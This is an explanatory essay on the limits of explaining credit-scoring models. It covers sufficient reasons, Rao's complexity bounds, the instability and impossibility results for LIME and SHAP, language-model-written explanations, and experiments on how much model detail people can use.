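Real classifiers fall between the majority vote and the single heavy feature. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) tested an ensemble of decision trees on census data, which they cut to 11 features so that they could search every combination. Being certain of the prediction took 4.3 features on average, or 39%. In most cases two features, or 18%, were enough for an average probability of 95%, and a single feature gave 88%. These probabilities are averages over cases,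 so for some people two features gave a probability below 95%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in images of 784 pixels. When they held ten pixels fixed and drew the rest from a model of realistic images, the classifier gave the same answer with 99% probability, averaged over 50 images. Neighbouring pixels tend to match in realistic images, so ten pixels carry information about many others.

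Izza and colleagues studied decision trees on more datasets, computing the smallest reasons for up to 500 cases in each. The table gives the average size of these reasons next to the average number of questions on the path each case follows through the tree.

| Dataset | Questions on path | Features for certainty | Features for 95% | Features for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
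| Skin diseases | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Letters | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Soybean diseases | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Spam | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Textures | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

All of these reasons are fairly short, even for the spam data with its 57 features, mostly because Izza and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of 16. The features on a path always guarantee the decision at its end, so a reason never needs more features than the path has questions. It often needs fewer, because the same feature can appear twice on a path and some questions don't matter. According to Marques-Silva, there is no limit to how many superfluous features a path can contain, so reading out the path isn't always the best way to explain a tree's decision.

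Accepting some error greatly reduced the average number of features an explanation had to name for spam, but hardly reduced it for letters. We therefore can't assume that 95% certainty will always require far fewer features than complete certainty.

Naive Bayes classifiers are closer to the bank's 300-term sum because they add up one number for every feature. Izza and colleagues tested them on ten datasets, including these five. In these tests they looked for short probabilistic reasons, aiming for at most four features, but didn't check that the reasons were the shortest.

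| Dataset | Features | Needed for certainty | Share of features | Needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 13 | 6.8 | 52% | 3.0 |
| Tumours | 16 | 5.3 | 33% | 3.0 |
| Votes | 17 | 5.3 | 31% | 4.0 |
| Mushrooms | 23 | 10.7 | 47% | 3.6 |
| Chess endgames | 37 | 12.2 | 33% | 5.0 |

This looks a lot like the majority vote. Across all ten datasets, explanations needed an average of 31% to 52% of the features for certainty, but only three to five features for 90% certainty, whether the classifier had 10 inputs or 37. If certainty still required a third of the features at 300, Ana's explanation would list 100 of them. That extrapolates from much smaller classifiers and could be wrong if a few features dominate. Some explanations were also longer than the averages suggest. On the chess data, 39% of cases needed more than four features even for 90% certainty.

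The probabilities in both tables are based on the assumption that every combination of feature values is equally likely. Among real applicants, some combinations are more common than others, since someone with a high income probably has a higher bank balance too. A reason that holds for 90% of all combinations might hold for 99% of real applicants, or for 70%. Wang and colleagues' approach avoids this problem but needs an accurate model of the data.

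### Larger networks

Neural networks have been the main difficulty since researchers first tried to compute such explanations for them in 2019. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) presents a faster method, which first explains a much smaller network built so that its explanations also hold for the original. The method then refines the small network step by step until the explanation contains no superfluous features. A user in a hurry can stop early with a longer explanation that is still correct.

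Other methods weaken the guarantee by letting each unnamed feature move only a small distance from its actual value, so that standard verifiers can check it. Boumazouza and colleagues used this approach to explain a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, on small colour photographs, where exact methods are impractical. Their method calculates the most that each pixel could contribute towards a different answer, and leaves a batch of pixels out of the explanation if their combined contribution is too small to change the answer. Checking pixels separately is not enough, because two pixels can each be irrelevant alone but change the answer together. The explanations were smaller than those of the best earlier method and faster to compute.

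Small changes are often the ones that matter for an image, but they may not be for a loan. If the guarantee covers only incomes between €3,900 and €4,100, Ana can't tell from it whether income mattered to her approval, since an income of €2,500 might have led to a refusal.

Another option is to choose a model that is easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) concerns networks that compute a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), algorithms can find the shortest certain reason for such a model with a number of checks that grows only in proportion to the number of features. But the shortest reason can still be long. The majority vote, for example, is an additive model whose shortest reason has 51 features.

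### Rao's limits on simple explanations

Sufficient reasons explain single decisions. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, asks how simple an explanation of the whole model can be. He treats an explanation as a surrogate *g* for the model *f*, and measures each by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

Rao's central theorem is that if *K*(*g*) is clearly smaller than *K*(*f*), then *g* and *f* must disagree on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, they would be the same function, and the short program for *g* would also be a program for *f*. The theorem is correct, but it nearly restates the definition. Its conclusion is also weak, because 300 yes-or-no features give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, and the bank will never see most of them.

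The theorem about smooth functions is more relevant to high-dimensional classifiers. A function is smooth in Rao's sense (Lipschitz continuous) if its output changes by at most *L* times the distance between two inputs. We can then describe it approximately by dividing the input space into small boxes and recording one output per box. With ten intervals per feature, three features need 1,000 boxes and 300 features need 10³⁰⁰. In general, for *d* features and a permitted error of δ (here an error, not a probability), the length of the description is at most of the order of

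$$\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^{d} \log\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)$$

when *d* is held fixed. Rao concludes that the complexity of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. But this formula is an upper limit. It shows that a description of that length is enough, and a much shorter one may exist. The bank's weighted sum is smooth, and 300 weights describe it perfectly.

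Rao also gives a lower limit, but it only requires a length of about *d* × log(*L*/δ), which grows in proportion to *d*, so it doesn't confirm that exponential growth is unavoidable, as he takes it to. A standard counting argument gives a stronger limit. If a function has a small bump in each of *N* boxes, and each bump can point up or down, there are 2^*N* such functions. If the bumps are larger than the permitted error, each function needs its own description. Some of these descriptions must then be about *N* bits long, and *N* grows exponentially with *d*. Some smooth functions therefore do need exponentially long explanations, but we can't tell from the number of features whether a given credit model is one of them.

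Rao's result about local explanations has a similar gap. He argues that near a single case, complexity grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. The proof works when the neighbourhood is so small that the model's output barely changes, and the explanation is then just that output. For larger neighbourhoods, his program has to return the right value for each part, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

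Data can also be simpler than the number of features suggests. If all 300 of the bank's features followed from three underlying quantities, such as wealth, income and payment habits, real applicants would lie on a three-dimensional surface within the 300-dimensional space, and the data's intrinsic dimension would be three. Rao proves that for smooth functions the intrinsic dimension can replace *d* in the exponent if the explanation only has to be accurate for data on that surface. In his example, 1,000-dimensional data that lie close to a 10-dimensional surface give an exponent of 10.

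The same thing can shorten sufficient reasons. Suppose the 101 features in the majority vote are copies of three answers, in groups of 34, 34 and 33. Any two groups make a majority, so when two groups agree, naming one feature from each is enough to guarantee the result in every case that can actually occur. An explanation that also has to cover impossible combinations still needs 51 features. However, an explanation fitted to normal data can fail for an unusual applicant, who may need one most.

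### Does regulation demand the impossible?

Rao's best-known conclusion is that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible explanation error. His proof assumes that people can only understand functions up to some complexity *k*. An unrestricted model can be more complex than that, in which case any explanation people can understand must differ from it somewhere.

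Rao's proof doesn't show that the difference matters. It relies on a bound on the worst-case error, which for a classifier is the same whether one answer is wrong or a billion are. He writes that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap between the model's complexity and *k* grows, but the bound doesn't depend on the size of that gap. If the model outputs a probability instead of a class, the bound is zero, because a slightly different probability can be as close to the original as we like.

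A model can also be too complex for anyone to understand fully and still have a simple, accurate explanation. Suppose the bank's model follows a three-feature rule, except that it reverses the decision for 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of its 300 yes-or-no features. Listing the exceptions takes nearly 300,000 bits, so the model is very complex by Rao's measure. Yet the three-feature rule is wrong for only 1,000 of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and probably for no applicant the bank will ever see.

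A more modest version of Rao's argument still holds. If a regulator sets both a maximum complexity and a maximum error, some models can't meet both, and demanding zero error makes this much more likely. A sensible requirement would therefore state how much error is acceptable and for which cases. Regulators couldn't use Kolmogorov complexity to check compliance, though, because no algorithm can compute it for every function.

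Program length also probably doesn't measure how hard something is for a person to understand. Rao says it corresponds to the minimal cognitive resources needed, but offers no evidence from human readers. A telephone directory contains a lot of information but is easy to use, while a few lines of code can generate numbers that look random to anyone who reads them. The majority vote over 1,001 features is a one-line program that most people would understand immediately, even though a sufficient reason for a unanimous case has to name 501 of them.

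## What a short list of important features leaves out

A sufficient reason may have to include a hundred features, and for a large model it can take too much computation to find. Most practitioners use feature attribution instead, and show only the few features with the largest attribution scores. According to Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, lenders now do this almost by default, training whichever model predicts best and then explaining it with LIME or SHAP.

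### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. It explains one decision by fitting a weighted sum to the black box's outputs around that case. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, describe the steps for data in tables:

1. Generate artificial cases, drawing each feature from a normal distribution fitted to the data, independently of the other features.
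2. Give each artificial case a weight that falls with its distance from the case to be explained.
3. Run the black box on all the artificial cases.
4. Put the features on a common scale and keep only a few of them. The user decides how many.
5. Fit a weighted sum of those features to the black box's outputs, counting nearby cases most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

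$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - x\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *f* is the black box, *x* the case, *z* an artificial case and Ω(*g*) a penalty for complexity. The constant σ sets how far "nearby" reaches. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. Each one estimates how much the output would change if that feature changed a little.

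### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, instead takes the difference between the classifier's output for Ana and its average output, and divides that difference among the features.

Suppose the bank approves anyone who earns at least €3,000 and has paid late at most once. Ana meets both conditions. Among past applicants, 60% meet the income condition and 80% meet the late-payment condition, independently, so the bank approves 48% of them. If we know only that Ana's income is high enough, her chance of approval is 80%. If we know only that she has few late payments, it is 60%. How much each fact raises her chance of approval depends on which we learn first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

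| Order | Income adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 32 points | 20 points |
| Late payments first | 40 points | 12 points |
| Average | 36 points | 16 points |

The two averages add up to 52 points, the difference between Ana's 100% and the usual 48%. With *d* features, the value for feature *j* is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni j} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \big)$$

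where *S* runs over all sets of features without *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when the features in *S* keep Ana's values and the rest come from other applicants.

For a weighted sum, this is each weight times the feature's distance from its average. If the average applicant earns €3,000, spends 40% of it on debts and has paid late once, the average score is 0.5. Ana scores 2 after her second late payment. Compared with the average, her income adds 2 points, her debts add 1 and her late payments subtract 1.5.

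Trees also have an exact shortcut. For other models, the formula needs 2^(*d*−1) sets for each of *d* features, which is four for three features and about 10⁹⁰ for 300, so programs use a sample of them. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the most common sampling version with at most 1,024 sets per case. Explaining 9,000 applicants with ten features each still took a day on one graphics processor.

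### How much the top five cover

Both methods can produce a number for all 300 features, but few people look at all of them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. The data scientists typically looked at the top five to ten features, and 21 of the 25 called the set of top features the most critical information they relied on.

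How much such a list leaves out depends on how evenly the attributions are spread. Ignore the signs for now and add up the sizes. If all the attributions are equally large, the top five of *n* features carry 5/*n* of the total. If they fall as 1/rank, so that the second is half as large as the first and the third a third as large, the top five carry

$$\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15}{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n}$$

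| Features | Top five, equal sizes | Top five, 1/rank | Effective number of features, 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63% | 84% | 6 |
| 30 | 17% | 57% | 17 |
| 100 | 5% | 44% | 40 |
| 300 | 1.7% | 36% | 83 |

If attribution across 300 features followed the 1/rank pattern, a list of the top ten would account for only 47% of it, and a refusal notice with four reasons would account for 33%. The pattern is at least realistic for smaller models. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, which has 17 inputs, the top five accounted for 67.4% of the attribution, close to the 66% that 1/rank predicts. Extending the pattern to 300 features is a guess.

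The last column of the table comes from a measure of complexity that Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) proposed in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. They divide the size of each attribution by the total, which gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and take the entropy of these shares:

$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}, \qquad \text{complexity} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

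Entropy is zero if one feature has all the attribution and ln *n* if *n* features share it equally. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of features, which is the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy. Ana's three attributions of 2, 1 and −1.5 have an effective number of 2.9. For 300 features whose attributions fall as 1/rank, the effective number is 83, so a list of five is far too short to describe the explanation, even though the first feature has 300 times the attribution of the last.

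A list can omit a large share of the attribution without being misleading, because the omitted attributions can cancel out. Suppose the top five features all count against Ana, and the other 295 count for or against her at random. Under the 1/rank pattern, if the largest attribution is 1, the top five add up to 2.28 and the rest typically to about 0.4 in either direction, so the top five nearly always determine the direction of the total. If all the attributions instead have size 1, the top five add up to 5 and the rest typically to about 17, so Ana learns almost nothing from the list. The signs of real attributions are not random, though. If her other 295 features mostly describe a healthy bank balance, they could add up to as much as 4 in her favour under the 1/rank pattern and outweigh the top five.

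### When all cases are equally far away

This assumes the attributions are right. LIME has a particular problem with many features because it weights artificial cases by their distance from the case being explained. As the number of features grows, the nearest artificial case becomes almost as far away as the farthest.

We can calculate how quickly this happens for pairs of random cases whose features are independent, normally distributed and on a common scale. We set σ² equal to the number of features, so the distance that counts as "nearby" grows as features are added.

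| | 3 features | 300 features |
|---|---|---|
| Distance that 1% of pairs fall below | 0.5 | 22.2 |
| Distance that 1% of pairs exceed | 4.8 | 26.8 |
| Ratio of the weights at these distances | about 1,800 | about 2 |

With three features, a close case counts about 1,800 times as much as a distant one, and the fitted sum describes the model near Ana. With 300 features, it counts only twice as much, so the sum describes the model's average behaviour across many different applicants. A much smaller σ would not help, because every weight would then be close to zero and the fit would depend on a handful of points.

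Visani and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model (an ensemble of trees built one after another) on credit data with 100 variables, and it predicted well. But LIME gave nearly all the variables similar, low importance and could not separate the relevant from the irrelevant. They didn't establish how important each variable was, so the similar scores might have been partly correct. Still, they advise practitioners to cut the number of features before training, which means that LIME works best on models with fewer features, where an explanation is less necessary.

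### Features that share or trade credit

Features in a credit file overlap. Suppose a bank stores payment history as 30 monthly features, each with 1% of the total attribution, and income as a single feature with 5%. Income will be near the top of the list, and payment history won't appear, even though it accounts for 30% of the total.

Attribution can also shift between features that carry the same information. If the bank and a credit bureau both count Ana's late payments and always agree, a model can subtract 1.5 points for the bank's count alone, 1.5 for the bureau's alone, or 0.75 for each. The three versions make identical predictions, but an attribution method will credit the bank's count in the first, the bureau's in the second and both in the third.

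Attribution methods also need a way to handle the features they leave out. LIME draws each feature separately, so it can create an applicant with no late payments at the bank and six at the bureau. Standard SHAP can do the same when it combines Ana's values with another applicant's. The model still produces outputs for these impossible applicants, and the explanation depends on those outputs. A conditional version of SHAP fills in only values that fit the known ones. But if the model uses only the bank's count, then knowing the bureau's count reveals the output equally well, and conditional SHAP gives each count half the credit. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses the bureau's data.

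Models that agree on a decision often differ in which features they rank as most important. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the SHAP values of models that made the same prediction for the same case, in 93,510 comparisons across 20 datasets. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of the comparisons, and all three differed in 8.0%. Overlapping features are probably only part of the reason, since the models also differed in the kinds of patterns they could represent. A bank that replaces its model could therefore refuse Ana again but give her different reasons.

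### Different methods, different lists

Even for one model, the list depends on the explanation method. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The interviewees counted it as disagreement if the top features, their order or the direction of their effects differed. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

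Krishna and colleagues measured agreement among six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. Agreement was lower on German credit data with 20 features than on criminal-justice data with seven. It was lowest for a news classifier whose features were words. In most comparisons between two methods on that classifier, fewer than 10% of the top 11 features had the same rank in both lists. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may worsen as the number of features increases.

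Some of that increase is expected from the number of features alone, since two random rankings put the same feature in a given position one time in seven with seven features and one time in 20 with 20. The datasets also differed in other ways. Users still don't know which list to believe, though. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

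Pratama and Tseng found milder disagreement between SHAP and LIME in their credit model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features on average, but with only 17 features in total, chance alone would give about six. The correlation between their rankings was 0.43, too weak to rule out chance. Pratama and Tseng averaged the methods' scores, but averaging can make an explanation longer. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one method gives all the credit to the first feature and another gives it all to the second, so the average includes both.

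*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that disagreement between them is informative only if both use the same baseline and the same rule for missing features. Otherwise they compute different quantities, and we should not expect them to agree. This is a fair answer to much of the evidence. LIME estimates a slope near Ana and SHAP estimates a difference from the average applicant, so both can be right. But a loan officer who sees only "top five reasons" can't tell which quantity the list is based on.

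The defence is weaker when a single method gives different explanations for the same case. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same model and case, each time with a new random sample of 100 background cases. In one example from the German credit data, the first run attributed a refusal to the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. The second attributed it to savings, the current account and credit history. The model predicted this refusal with high confidence, and in general high confidence did not guarantee stable explanations. Larger background samples help but require more computation. Summarising the background into clusters also reduced the variation, but the resulting explanations could be far from those based on the full data.

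A feature ranking can stay nearly the same even when the importance scores behind it change. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands while keeping the prediction model fixed. The SHAP values for age shifted by more than SHAP's own random variation in all six conditions, yet the order of the features barely changed. For LIME, rerunning the method changed the order more than the age bands did.

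### When attributions are no better than guessing

Even if the bank solves these problems and always gives Ana the same list, she might misread it. If income has a positive attribution, she will probably conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be no more reliable than guessing.

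Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a comparison group:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

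The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the comparison group must include values outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in any given way near the case and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

Suppose two networks use income as their only feature. Both give Ana, who earns €4,000, a 60% chance of approval, and both average 40% over all applicants. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be +20 points in each. But near €4,000 the first network's output rises with income while the second's falls, and their outputs at incomes far from Ana's keep both averages at 40%. Ana therefore can't tell from the +20 which network she is dealing with.

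Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a limit on any test that uses only the attributions to choose between two such possibilities:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of accepting the first possibility when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second when it is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 50% for each, which reaches the limit.

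The theorem is about the worst-case model, so SHAP could still work well on ordinary ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, most of which had roughly ten features, but every method was near chance on images.

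The bank can answer Ana's question more directly by changing the income it enters for her and running the model again. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, if a model's output can't change faster than its input, five random trials within a 5% range have a 92% chance of revealing that a feature can move the output by 1%. Checking 300 features one at a time would then take 1,500 runs, which requires little computing time. Checking combinations is much harder because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features together.

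### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

The strongest recent evidence for attribution comes from Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it.

For SHAP, they averaged the attributions of many training cases within ranges of each feature's value. This gives one curve per feature, showing how much a given income, for example, usually adds to or subtracts from the model's output. To predict a new case, they looked up each of its feature values on the matching curve and added the results. They fitted only a constant, so a good score had to come from the explanation. They treated LIME the same way, and included two methods that produce curves directly. One of these, partial dependence, sets a feature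 to a chosen value in every case and averages the model's outputs.

On 13 real datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced 80% of the variance in the black-box models' outputs, compared with 70% for partial dependence and 54% for LIME. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, the curves did worse than always predicting the average, so the test score does depend on the content of the explanation.

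The ranking of the methods depended on whether the features were related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if all features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence in artificial data with independent features, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are related. Partial dependence probably does worse there because it evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a high income with a low earner's bank balance.

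They also used the AUC to measure how well the rebuilt models predicted the true outcomes. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
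| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer present this as a reply to Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. The black box was the most accurate model, and its SHAP explanation contained nearly as much information about the outcome as the additive model did. A bank could therefore keep the extra accuracy and still show almost everything an interpretable model would have shown. They add that this doesn't settle the debate, which also concerns matters such as auditing and the right to contest a decision.

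The result rebuts the claim that attributions are mostly noise, but it doesn't support a list of five features, because the SHAP score uses the complete curves of every feature. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation scattered across forty features would score well on their test and be useless in practice. Their widest dataset had 57 features. The black box's advantage of 0.017 over the additive model comes from interactions between features. No sum of separate curves can convey these interactions, so the explanation leaves out the part of the model that would justify using a black box.

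Selbæk and Hammer also tested common quality scores by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether the originals scored better. The originals scored better 98% of the time on a good measure of faithfulness, but only 32% of the time on Bhatt and colleagues' entropy measure and 35% on a similar measure of sparseness, both worse than chance. Random damage tends to inflate a few attributions, which makes the explanation look simpler. Bhatt and colleagues never meant entropy to measure correctness, and they list faithfulness as a separate requirement. But a bank that chose the explanation method with the shortest lists could end up with the wrong reasons.

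### Turning attributions into sentences

Applicants don't read tables of attributions, so some developers pass the top features to a language model and ask it to write the explanation. Pratama and Tseng did this for their credit model. They gave Microsoft's phi-2, a small language model, the four strongest features and the direction of each one's effect, and asked for two or three plain sentences. In the case they audited, phi-2 wrote that three of the four features raised the applicant's risk, although according to the attributions they lowered it.

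This is one documented failure of a small, old model, and current models would probably copy the directions more reliably. But the mistake is easy to make, because a feature doesn't always affect the estimate in the same direction. Income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the other half, so a writer who relies on common sense will often be wrong. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking the text after the model writes it, since instructions beforehand were not enough.

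Correct sentences can still be uninformative. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied three language models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Another language model saw one question and a model's answer to it, then predicted the same model's answer to a different question about the passage. Hong and Roth measured how much an explanation of the first answer improved these predictions.

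| The explanation names | Gain with one item | Gain with three items |
|---|---|---|
| Important sentences | 13.8 points | 16.9 points |
| Important sentences and words | 8.6 points | 8.1 points |
| Important words | about 0 | slightly above 0 |

Naming more items helped when they were whole sentences, but not when the explanation mixed sentences with words. Having another language model rewrite the top items as fluent prose added only about two points. The full sentences may have helped partly because the predicting model's instructions didn't include the passage, so each quotation added new facts. But Hong and Roth also tried randomly picked sentences for one of the three models, and those gained only 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence.

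An entry such as "debt share" in a credit explanation identifies an input but doesn't describe how the model uses it.

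## How much of an explanation people can use

A fuller explanation would tell Ana how the model uses her debts and every other feature, but it would also be longer, and people can't use an explanation beyond a certain length. That length depends on readers as much as on models, so researchers have tried to find it by experiment.

### Seven items, or four

The best-known limit comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller (not the Miller who reviewed research on explanation). He suggested that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which keeps information available for immediate use. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks, or meaningful groups of items. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates the difference between items and chunks with the seven separate digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2 and the twelve digits 911 007 101 123, which are only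 four chunks for someone who recognises them. The limit also varies with the material. People recall around eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, seven is an upper estimate of how many items people can hold in working memory with help from long-term memory, and the limit is about four when researchers minimise that help. In an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words.

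Neither number limits how much a page can contain. George Miller made this point in a letter reproduced in Tufte's *The magical number seven, plus or minus two* (2003). He was replying to a technical editor at a company where a director wanted no list in its documents to exceed seven, or perhaps nine, items. Miller wrote that seven was a limit on immediate recall and on telling apart stimuli that vary in only one way, such as pitch, and that neither limit has anything to do with people's capacity to understand printed text.

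The difficulty of an explanation probably depends more on how much the reader has to combine than on how much is printed. A table of 300 weights does not overload working memory just by being long, because the reader can look at it again. Looking up one weight is easy, but to work out the effect of a dozen changes, the reader has to remember a running total while finding and multiplying the next weight.

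### Two features or eight

The largest experiments on this question are the four in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which had 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway.

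Everyone who had a model also saw the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Only the description of the model differed. Some participants learned that it used two features, and others that it used all eight. Within each of these groups, some saw the model's weights and others saw it as a black box. The two-feature model was:

*Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000*

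The eight-feature model kept these numbers and added six more weights, which made almost no difference to its accuracy.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. All participants practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

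People who saw the two-feature model's weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, and their own estimates were the least accurate and the furthest from the model's. A second experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States gave the same results. The table compares the group that saw eight weights with the average of the other three groups that had a model. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

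| How much worse the eight-weight group did | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Staying close to the model's prediction | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Estimating the price | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Even eight weights caused trouble, which is worrying for a model with 300. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and had not preregistered it as a hypothesis. They also point out that the eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms. This weight corrects for the bedrooms and bathrooms that the model already counts, but it looks like a mistake and may have put people off.

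Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. People with any model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured the model's influence more directly. Participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. If $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the second and *m* the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

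$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

which is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. Again, there was no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

### Missing a large mistake

The last two apartments in each of these experiments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented one of the two apartments, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model valued it at about $1.5 million.

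Anyone who knows the weights can see where that number comes from. Yet people who saw the weights corrected it less than people who did not, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second. The other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People without any model made the best estimates of its price, and those who saw the weights made the worst.

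In the third experiment, seeing the weights did not do this harm. Participants had already priced all the apartments themselves, so they may have noticed the odd layouts before the model could distract them. The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people, some of whom saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people again corrected the model less if they saw its weights. With the message, estimates improved, and the difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't was no longer significant.

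Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely cause is information overload, with the details of the model drawing attention away from the apartment. This explanation fits the fourth experiment less well, because that experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are not much to take in. Perhaps a visible formula makes a bad prediction look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each add up to over a million dollars. The red message would help in either case, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

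The message also depended on the researchers knowing which apartments were unusual. To warn its loan officers in the same way, a bank would need a separate method for detecting unusual applicants.

The visible weights did help the researchers, who invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue it. An auditor looking for a model's weaknesses is in a similar position, while a loan officer who handles one case after another is more like the participants.

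### What makes rules slow to use

People may struggle with weighted sums mainly because they require arithmetic. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied if-then rules instead in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. Participants used the rules to choose food or medicine for aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For example, a rule might be that if an alien is calm, or is nodding in sunny weather, it should get either spices or vegetables with grains.

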